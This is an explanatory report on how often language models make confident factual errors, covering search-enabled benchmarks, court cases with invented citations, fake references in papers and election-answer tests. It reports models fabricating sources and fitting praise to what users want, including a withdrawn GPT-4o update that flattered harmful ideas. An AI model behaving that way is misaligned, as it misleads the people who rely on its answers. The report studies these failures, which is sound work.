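On some subjects, models make so few errors on their own that search can correct little. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had hallucination rates as low as about 1% without browsing on LongFact, a test that checks long answers about well-documented topics claim by claim.

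### How HalluHard checks citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because they thought existing tests had become too easy for models that can search. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of commercial AI tools for legal research. One is whether a witness may testify that a man accused of assault had said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions are based on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with 5 to 30.

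Each question starts a three-turn conversation. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions in each subject except programming. They sampled five claims from each answer, which gave up to 1,500 claims per subject.

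An automated judge, based on a small version of GPT-5, then searches for each cited source and reads relevant passages from its full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a claim says that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it says the answers should not change over time. Earlier automated judges often saw only the short extracts in search results, so they could miss an error like this.

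Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims about research papers by hand. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content decisions. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content decisions.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge examines each one as a whole. It counts an answer as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

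HalluHard's rates are shares of the claims the judge could check (or of whole answers, for programming), so they are not comparable with the hallucination rates from *AA-Omniscience*. HalluHard also counts a true claim as a hallucination if its source supports only part of it or, for legal claims, if the citation gives the wrong year. The requirement to cite especially disadvantages a model without search, which has to produce every reference from memory.

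### What search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search. The table gives their hallucination rates.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
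| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and reduced it by 29% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking on law and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The gains on law were small, possibly because many of these questions are about well-known rules, which models remember better than the details of a research paper. Reasoning made more difference. Without search, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46.4% on the legal questions with reasoning turned off and 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting. With search at the default setting, its rate was 35.6%. But more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.2 did worse at the medium setting than at the low one, and Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well at all three of its settings.

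Both models used ordinary web search, so these figures do not apply to legal research tools that search a curated database of court decisions. Such a tool should be less likely to cite a nonexistent case, but it could still misread a real one.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the references themselves were wrong. Subtracting this rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source that did not fully support them.

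| Model | Wrong reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references for both models. But GPT-5.2 Thinking cited real papers for unsupported claims almost as often with search as without it. Most of its references existed, but nearly half of all its claims went beyond what the cited paper said, which a user who only checked that the references existed would have missed.

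Fan and colleagues suggest that the type of source each model cited helps explain the difference between them. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open directly from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are usually ordinary web pages. If this explanation is right, many of GPT-5.2's failures occurred because it described papers it had not fully read, and developers could prevent some of these failures by giving the model access to the text.

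A comparison of two models can't show how much search helps in general. Fan and colleagues left out Google's models with search because the judge could not open the links they returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. All the models they tested date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Rates were already falling that year. Without search or reasoning, OpenAI's average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 in August to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 in December.

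### Why errors grow over a conversation

In law, research and medicine, the models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a model reading the whole conversation before each reply. If its first answer to the lawyer cites *Varghese*, the model predicts its second answer from text that includes *Varghese*, and it may cite the case again or build an argument on it.

To test this explanation, they counted how many wrong references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. The share ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166). Most wrong references did not reappear, so repetition may explain only part of the increase.

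The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The model that wrote them had instructions to be specific, and a specific question is more likely to require a fact that the answering model lacks. Asking the same follow-up questions in a new conversation would help separate the two effects.

Programming showed the opposite trend. Those conversations tended to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which left less room for invented code. So long conversations do not always become less accurate. But a lawyer who suspects an early answer was wrong would do better to start a new conversation than to continue the old one.

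### When the document lacks the answer

Retrieval often returns a page that is relevant but doesn't contain the fact the user wants. The model then has to detect that the fact is missing.

In 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models for a figure that did not appear in a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%. Yet when GPT-5.5 had to answer from memory on *AA-Omniscience*, its hallucination rate was 86%, meaning that it usually guessed when it could not recall the answer.

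Misleading details make the task harder. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a September 2026 test in which a marketplace for AI services asked 16 models to extract facts from web pages that lacked them but contained something similar. A page with no current price might say "Was $493.00", and one with no author might name a fact-checker. The models filled in the missing fact 70.7% of the time.

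When the prompt told the models to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, the figure fell to 20.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 inventions to 6 on 36 pages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 to 1. Earn an Honest Dollar ran the test only once, on a small number of pages designed to mislead, so the exact rates mean little. The large drop still suggests that many of these errors came from how the models interpreted the task, since the instruction gave them no new information about the pages.

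### Whether performance without search still matters

Language models still hallucinate in HalluHard's tests, even when they can search. These results contradict Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that language models no longer hallucinate, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. A more defensible view is that tests without search no longer matter much, because developers train their models to look things up and users seldom need an answer from memory alone.

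Even with search, models have to rely partly on what they learned in training. A long answer may contain dozens of factual claims, and searching for each one would be slow and expensive. A model also needs some knowledge to write a good query and recognize a doubtful source.

Another experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that models may not detect when they need to search. They asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works and more likely to give false answers about the real ones. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes obscure facts as a "dangerous middle zone", where the model has enough information to treat a question as answerable and fills in likely details. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a model's tendency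 to decline.

If models use a similar sense of familiarity to decide whether to search, they will sometimes skip the search when they most need it. The experiment did not test this directly. A developer could avoid the problem by making the model search before every factual answer, and tests with search are the better guide to an assistant that does this. Tests without search still indicate what a model is likely to do when it doesn't search or when the search finds nothing.

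### How far the 2024 claim holds

Search does not eliminate the problem, as Hicks and colleagues argued. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average hallucination rate in HalluHard, but about 30% of its claims about law, research and medicine failed the check even with search and instructions to cite its sources.

Search does reduce the problem, however. GPT-5 answered about 44% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, while GPT-5 Thinking with search answered less than 5% wrongly. On HalluHard's medical questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by about two-thirds. The more specific prediction in the 2024 paper was that models with search would remain "fairly likely to provide fake information" without very specific instructions. That fits GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers about research papers but not short questions with answers on the web. The instruction that made the largest difference in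 the extraction test was also short and general.

Even a large reduction in errors may not be enough for someone who relies on every citation. With search, 7% of the references in Claude Opus 4.5's research answers were wrong. If such errors occurred independently, a memo with ten citations would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one. A lawyer could detect a nonexistent case by looking it up, but would have to read a real one to discover that it does not support the claim.

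## Records of everyday use

Courts have produced the most detailed public record of model errors that users missed, because an opponent or a judge may check citations that a lawyer did not. Researchers have also searched scientific papers for invented references and put voters' questions to popular chatbots. These records are closer to ordinary use than benchmarks are, but many count only the errors, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

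### Court decisions about invented material

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, began a public database of court decisions about false material generated by AI, usually invented citations. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

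Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 885 such entries and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of AI hallucination cases in the United Kingdom. He knew of two or three in February 2025 and had listed 100 by October 2026, though some are only suspected or disputed. Lee (2026) writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that he had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by then, and that he was wrong.

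Some of these filings contain errors other than invented cases. Of 50 entries in Charlotin's database dated from April 22 to May 6, 2026, 42 involved invented material and 21 involved false quotations or misrepresented cases. Six of those 21 involved no invented material, so checking that each case existed would not have caught their errors.

Some of the errors came from officials. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a case where both a prosecutor and a judge had used false citations.

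The largest American penalty involving a lawyer was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they supposedly supported, and the court called this a coverup. The median penalty was far smaller, at $3,000, among the 158 of 587 entries involving lawyers in which Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1. These figures include both fines and awards of legal fees.

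In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practicing before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologized. The severity of a sanction therefore depends partly on what the lawyer did afterwards, so it is a poor measure of how serious the model's error was.

### Why the count rises and falls

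The number of decisions depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, how often those filings contain invented material, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Suppose people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and courts discuss a quarter of those in decisions. The database gains 50 entries. If people prepare 40,000 such filings the next year, only 1% contain an invented case, and courts discuss half of those, the database gains 200 entries, four times as many, even though the error rate has halved.

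The use of AI in legal work has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. Estimates of AI drafting are uncertain, however, because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

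The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The fall is some evidence that errors have become rarer, since use does not seem to have declined. But lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation. The counts for the latest quarters are probably also incomplete, because Charlotin seems to have found many earlier decisions late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only about 712 in late December 2025, so he seems to have added more than 200 of those after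 that.

The database also can't show which models improved. A decision may come months after the filing, and the tool is listed as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 entries name ChatGPT or another GPT model and 14 name Claude, but the difference could reflect how many lawyers use each.

### Invented references in scientific papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They counted correct references as well as doubtful ones, so they could calculate a rate. Some references had failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and treated the later excess over it as an estimate of invented references.

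The table gives their estimates for August 2025. The first three collections contain papers that authors post before journal publication, while PubMed Central contains published journal articles.

| Collection | Invented share of all references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
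| SSRN (mainly social sciences and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider this a low estimate because they counted only titles that don't exist, not real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

These percentages do not measure the models' error rates, since authors found most of their references without AI or checked what it gave them. If one-tenth of the references on arXiv had come from a model, an overall rate of 0.39% would mean that 3.9% of the model's references were invented and went unnoticed by the authors. The share can also rise because more authors use AI, even if the models make fewer errors. The data end in August 2025, before any of today's leading models were released.

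### Questions about news and voting

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of them reliably, according to its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. None repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects, but some presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

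In a handful of cases, Full Fact also found clear inconsistencies between answers to the same question on different days. Randomness in how the model chooses tokens, new search results or an update to the model can cause this. Someone who asks only once cannot tell that the answer is unstable.

Other tests check whether models repeat false stories in circulation. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a monitor run by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in 2024 and 35% in August 2025. In an analysis of fake images and other online falsehoods, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about those claims, so publishing a correction helps only if the system finds and uses it.

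Voting rules are another hard subject, because they change often and differ between states. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. Gardner judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The project had collected 151,872 answers on all subjects, but Gardner does not give the size of the October sample, so the margin of error is unclear.

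According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have registered too late.

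When NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings.

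ChatGPT's lower rate may be partly due to a partnership with Democracy Works, an outside organization. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT would display the organization's registration and voting information when people asked about those subjects. If it was doing so during the test, some of its advantage may have come from that information and not from the model.

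Three other tests give some idea of how much the result depends on the method. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an early 2024 test in which a panel rated chatbots' answers. One incorrect answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) focused on states chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed.

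| Test | Date | What the figure counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | Early 2024 | Inaccurate, according to most raters | About half |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD | September 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated answers to general questions in English | About 12% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated answers on voting logistics | 13.9% |

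The two figures from autumn 2026 are much lower than the two earlier ones, but the questions, chatbots and standards all changed, so the table doesn't establish a trend. Long answers are also more likely to contain at least one error than short ones. ISD found another 16% of answers incomplete or unclear rather than false. None of the four figures separates errors stated as fact from hedged errors.

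A rate from a test also does not show how many people received a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting in a week shortly before it was published. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), also from Anthropic, put the share on Election Day at more than 5%. If the error rate and the total number of daily conversations were the same, Claude would have given about ten times as many wrong answers about elections on Election Day as on an average day in the earlier week.

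### Whether people notice the errors

In every court case in Charlotin's database, somebody eventually noticed the error. Courts are unusually good at catching errors because the other side has a reason to look for them. A person at home who asks a chatbot about a deadline has no opponent checking the answer.

Moderators and reviewers miss most invented references in scientific papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The preprints' authors had presumably missed them too. Papers by larger teams had lower rates of invented references, perhaps because more people read the draft, although larger teams may also use AI differently.

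Most of the wrong answers in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues had no clear hedge, so an answer's wording gives readers little help in spotting errors. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found in 2024 that even people who set out to check answers may accept wrong ones.

Total harm need not rise as errors become rarer, even if each error becomes more likely to mislead someone. Some people worry that this will happen because users who seldom see a mistake will stop checking, which is plausible. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and users catch 40 of the errors and rely on the other 60. If a better model makes only 20 errors and users stop checking, they rely on 20 wrong answers instead of 60.

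Carelessness can cancel out the improvement only if errors fall by a smaller proportion than the share people used to catch, which is 40% in this example. People caught only about 15% of the invented references in biology preprints, so if authors submitted 20% fewer of them, fewer would reach print even if journals stopped checking.

This calculation assumes that people keep asking the same number of questions and that the stakes stay the same. Someone who comes to trust a chatbot may use it for more things, including medical or legal decisions where one mistake can do serious harm. Total harm could then rise even if the error rate falls.

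The evidence that rare errors are harder to spot is indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the invented references were scattered among real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that the moderators rejected as in those they accepted. Both findings would make sense if a few false references in a sound paper attract less attention than many in a poor one. But the moderators may have rejected the worst papers for other faults, and neither finding shows that people checked less because models had improved.

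The court records can't settle this either. Charlotin's count would fall if lawyers and judges checked citations less as models improved, even if the number of false citations stayed the same. Less checking seems unlikely after so much publicity, but ruling it out would require checking a random sample of filings, including those that nobody had challenged.

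## Predictions and trends

In June 2023, the head of an AI company predicted that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025. That August, a linguist told the Associated Press that the problem could not be fixed. Models have since improved a great deal but still make confident errors, so both predictions have some support. Whether either was right depends on what counts as a solution, which forecasters have rarely defined.

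### What "solved" could mean

In the strictest sense, eliminating confident factual error means that a model never makes a false statement. No expert or encyclopedia meets this standard. A model could meet it by declining every question outside a reliable database, as in OpenAI's example, but few people would want to use such a model.

A weaker standard would allow false statements as long as they carry a warning. A model that met this standard would make no confident factual errors, but it could do so by adding "probably" to every sentence, and readers would soon ignore the word. Useful warnings would have to distinguish doubtful claims from reliable ones, which the five models that Sadi and colleagues tested barely managed.

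One could also compare the model with a competent person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more of Cash and colleagues' trivia questions correctly than people did, so on that test a model had passed this standard by early 2025. But a model could make fewer mistakes than a competent lawyer and still make some that a competent lawyer wouldn't, such as inventing a precedent and its docket number when it can't find a real one.

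For most users, the practical question is whether errors are rare enough for a particular job. Suppose it costs c to check an answer, an error that slips through costs L, and the model is wrong with probability e. If checking always finds the error, a user can sensibly skip it only when

e < c / L.

If checking a citation takes $25 worth of a lawyer's time and a false one would bring a $5,000 penalty, the lawyer can skip the check only if fewer than 0.5% of citations are false. If checking an answer takes $1 worth of a cook's effort and an error would ruin a $5 dinner, the cook can accept an error rate of up to 20%. At an error rate of 5%, the cook can stop checking but the lawyer still can't.

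Three people with apparently different views in 2023 all expected language models to keep making some errors. In *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*, O'Brien (2023) quotes Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who said there would always be "some rate" of inaccurate predictions. Shane Orlick, the president of the writing tool Jasper, doubted that models would ever be perfect but thought they would keep improving. The linguist Emily Bender said "This isn't fixable", but allowed that developers might tune models to be right more often. Unlike the other two, she thought the remaining errors would make the models unsuitable for the uses that companies proposed.

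### How the early forecasts turned out

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* reprints the exchange that followed. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast. He then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as "model still goofs 20% of the time".

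Suleyman's prediction was wrong in the ordinary sense of its words. Under the 20% definition, whether he was right depends on the test, even if he had until the end of 2025. GPT-5 Thinking with search got at most 4.9% of SimpleQA's short questions wrong, well within the limit, but GPT-5 without search got about 44% wrong. On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at about 30%. Marcus and Suleyman would have needed to agree on a test to settle a bet.

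In January 2024, Suleyman told a World Economic Forum session in Davos that a model can give slightly different answers to the same question each time. He said many people called this hallucination, but "I actually think about it more as creativity". However, varied answers are not necessarily false, and a model can give the same false answer every time.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more cautious. At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who develops recipe-writing systems, asked him about hallucinations. Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and said that "at that point we won't still talk about these".

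The two years ended in June 2025. That April, OpenAI had released o4-mini, which got 75% of SimpleQA's questions wrong from memory. GPT-5, released in August, was a clearer improvement and was far less likely than o3 to give confident answers about missing charts. Altman's first prediction came true slightly late, and only for some kinds of error. His second did not come true, since OpenAI published a paper called "Why Language Models Hallucinate" later that year.

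Raza Habib, a co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, gave the shortest deadline for solving hallucinations. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, reports that Habib called himself optimistic and, when pressed for a date in April 2024, answered "Within a year." Habib reasoned that base models are well calibrated and that training on human preferences undoes that calibration, so developers only have to preserve what the model has already learned. His deadline passed in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o4-mini.

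Habib's explanation of the problem has proved more accurate than the date he predicted. Experiments have found that models often retain useful estimates of uncertainty after preference training, even when their wording doesn't reflect them. But base models are not calibrated on everything, so on some questions they have no useful estimate for later training to preserve.

Crovitz, a co-head of the news-rating company NewsGuard, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. He thought AI companies had every incentive to fix the problem because they wanted to license their models to businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information. In NewsGuard's own later monitoring, however, the rate at which leading chatbots repeated false claims nearly doubled between 2024 and August 2025. (Crovitz had an interest in the subject, since NewsGuard licenses its ratings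 to Microsoft for use in Copilot.)

The skeptics' predictions are harder to score because they mostly had no dates. Bender went too far when she said that a model's output is correct only "by chance". GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory, which chance can't explain because most of them have a huge number of possible answers. But she also predicted that the errors left after tuning would be in obscure cases, where readers would be less likely to notice them. That fits later evidence from HalluHard and the papers with invented references.

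Suleyman, Altman and Marcus do not seem to have said publicly in 2026 how they think these forecasts turned out. A forecast can be scored only if it specifies the kind of system, the questions, the acceptable error rate, the date, and whether a refusal or a hedged mistake counts as an error.

### How long known weaknesses last

Repeating old experiments on new models is an alternative to asking experts. Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026). They tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they used the same setup on every model, then fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date.

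The relative effect, e, is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. A finding has "expired" if e is 0.2 or less on the trend line at the end of September 2026.

One of the 50 findings comes from William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews, looked for every work it cited, and found that 55% of the citations were fake. If the effect is measured by that percentage, the finding expires when the rate falls to 11%. The newest models did much better than this. Queen and Zou report that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, says the rate for the leading models is at or approaching zero.

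| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinating in niche subjects, inventing the names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring its own output when judging, fitting praise to the user's preference, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

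Models have nearly stopped inventing citations in this test. They still make errors about niche subjects, although less often than before. This is roughly what one would expect if the remaining errors concern facts that rarely appear in the training text.

The results for flattery are mixed too. Models have become more likely to praise something because the user likes it, but less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, which matters more for factual accuracy. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which compares models from four years of releases, also found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends more on which company built it.

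News coverage of Queen and Zou's work emphasized that the weaknesses that disappeared took an average of about 16 months to do so. The Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026) reports that the quickest to disappear was reasoning for too long about simple arithmetic, which models stopped doing within six weeks of the finding's publication. The slowest was a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient, which lasted more than three years.

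The 16-month average leaves out every weakness that has not yet disappeared. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable after two years, so the typical weakness lasts more than two years, though it may be much smaller by then. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects had disappeared or become substantially smaller within 15 months of publication.

The choice of findings probably makes progress look faster than it is. Researchers tend to cite the most striking results, which have the most room to shrink. Developers also know about famous failures, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and can train their models to avoid them. And because the experiments all start from known weaknesses, they can't detect new ones.

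A literature review is also a fairly easy test of citations, since the model can often choose well-known works. HalluHard's questions about particular papers are harder, and Claude Opus 4.5 got more than a third of its references wrong when it answered them without search. Zhao and colleagues found invented references spreading through scientific papers in 2025, but their data end before the newest models came out. Authors may also use older or cheaper models than the ones in Queen and Zou's case study.

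### Why published evidence is often out of date

Researchers usually publish tests of models long after the models come out. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days (nearly 16 months) old when the work appeared online. Someone who reads such a study a year later is learning about a model more than two years old.

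The share of the publications that tested models at least a year old rose from 15.8% in 2023 to 68.7% by 2026. Some increase was inevitable because few widely used models were a year old in early 2023, but the share has not fallen much since 2024.

Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper that found doctoral students did better than generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The paper tested GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a similar problem with a study of AI therapy that tested GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

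Old results can still hold for new models, as several of Queen and Zou's did. But someone who cites one as evidence of a lasting problem should check whether anyone has repeated it on newer models. This applies to some of the most useful hallucination tests too. For example, every model in HalluHard's published comparison dates from 2025.

### Whether companies want models that decline

The best-known argument that confident errors will persist is that new rare facts, such as court rulings, prices and local deadlines, appear every day. But a model could decline questions about them or look up the answers, so the argument must also explain why developers would not make models do either.

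One proposed reason why confident errors persist is commercial. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, says in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that developers optimize for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) argues that developers tolerate invented answers because a refusal is visible and draws criticism, while an invented answer looks like success. This is plausible, but his evidence is about how models behave, not why developers accept that behavior.

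Some executives have described hallucination as part of what they sell. ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that Altman, speaking at a conference in 2023, linked much of the value of systems like ChatGPT to their hallucinations. Orlick called hallucinations "an added bonus" for Jasper's customers, who used them as marketing ideas. Habib wanted models that could act as "conjecture machines" and help create new knowledge.

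None of these uses requires a confident factual error. A slogan is not a claim about the world, and a scientist can use a conjecture that the model labels as a conjecture. A company could therefore keep most of what these executives value while training its models to mark guesses as guesses.

Companies have released models that often decline to answer, which is evidence against a strong version of the commercial argument, that no company would sell such a model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered at least a third of the questions on *AA-Omniscience*. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of SimpleQA's questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini.

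The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that companies can reduce guessing but don't always choose to, and may reverse that choice later. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still guessed at nearly every *AA-Omniscience* question it couldn't answer, well after the company had shown with gpt-5-thinking-mini that it could train a model to abstain. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also rarely declined to answer. Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, guessed much less often.

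Users also do not always reward a model for pleasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because people complained that it praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. According to Gubailovsky, the company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings, which supports Klein's point about what developers optimize for.

Whether confident errors persist depends partly on who a company's customers are. A law firm or hospital may lose a great deal from a false answer, while someone brainstorming slogans loses little. Crovitz's argument that business customers would demand accuracy was too optimistic about 2024, but it may become stronger as companies sell more AI to professional users. Google's decision to release Carbon, which often answers "I don't know", doesn't show that people like using it. Whether they keep using it would be better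 evidence.

### What checking costs and who pays

Even a company that wants accurate answers has to decide how much computing to use for them. Comparing two answers, as Kalai and colleagues did, roughly doubles the computing needed to generate an answer. Farquhar and colleagues' method needs ten answers. A report with 30 factual claims may need 30 searches, and the model then has to process the results.

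A system can save money by checking only doubtful answers. Suppose it generates one answer to every question, then ten more if the first seems doubtful. If that happens for 10% of questions, it generates an average of two answers per question, compared with 11 if it checked every question. But this method misses any error the model makes without showing doubt, so its usefulness depends on how often the model shows doubt when it is wrong.

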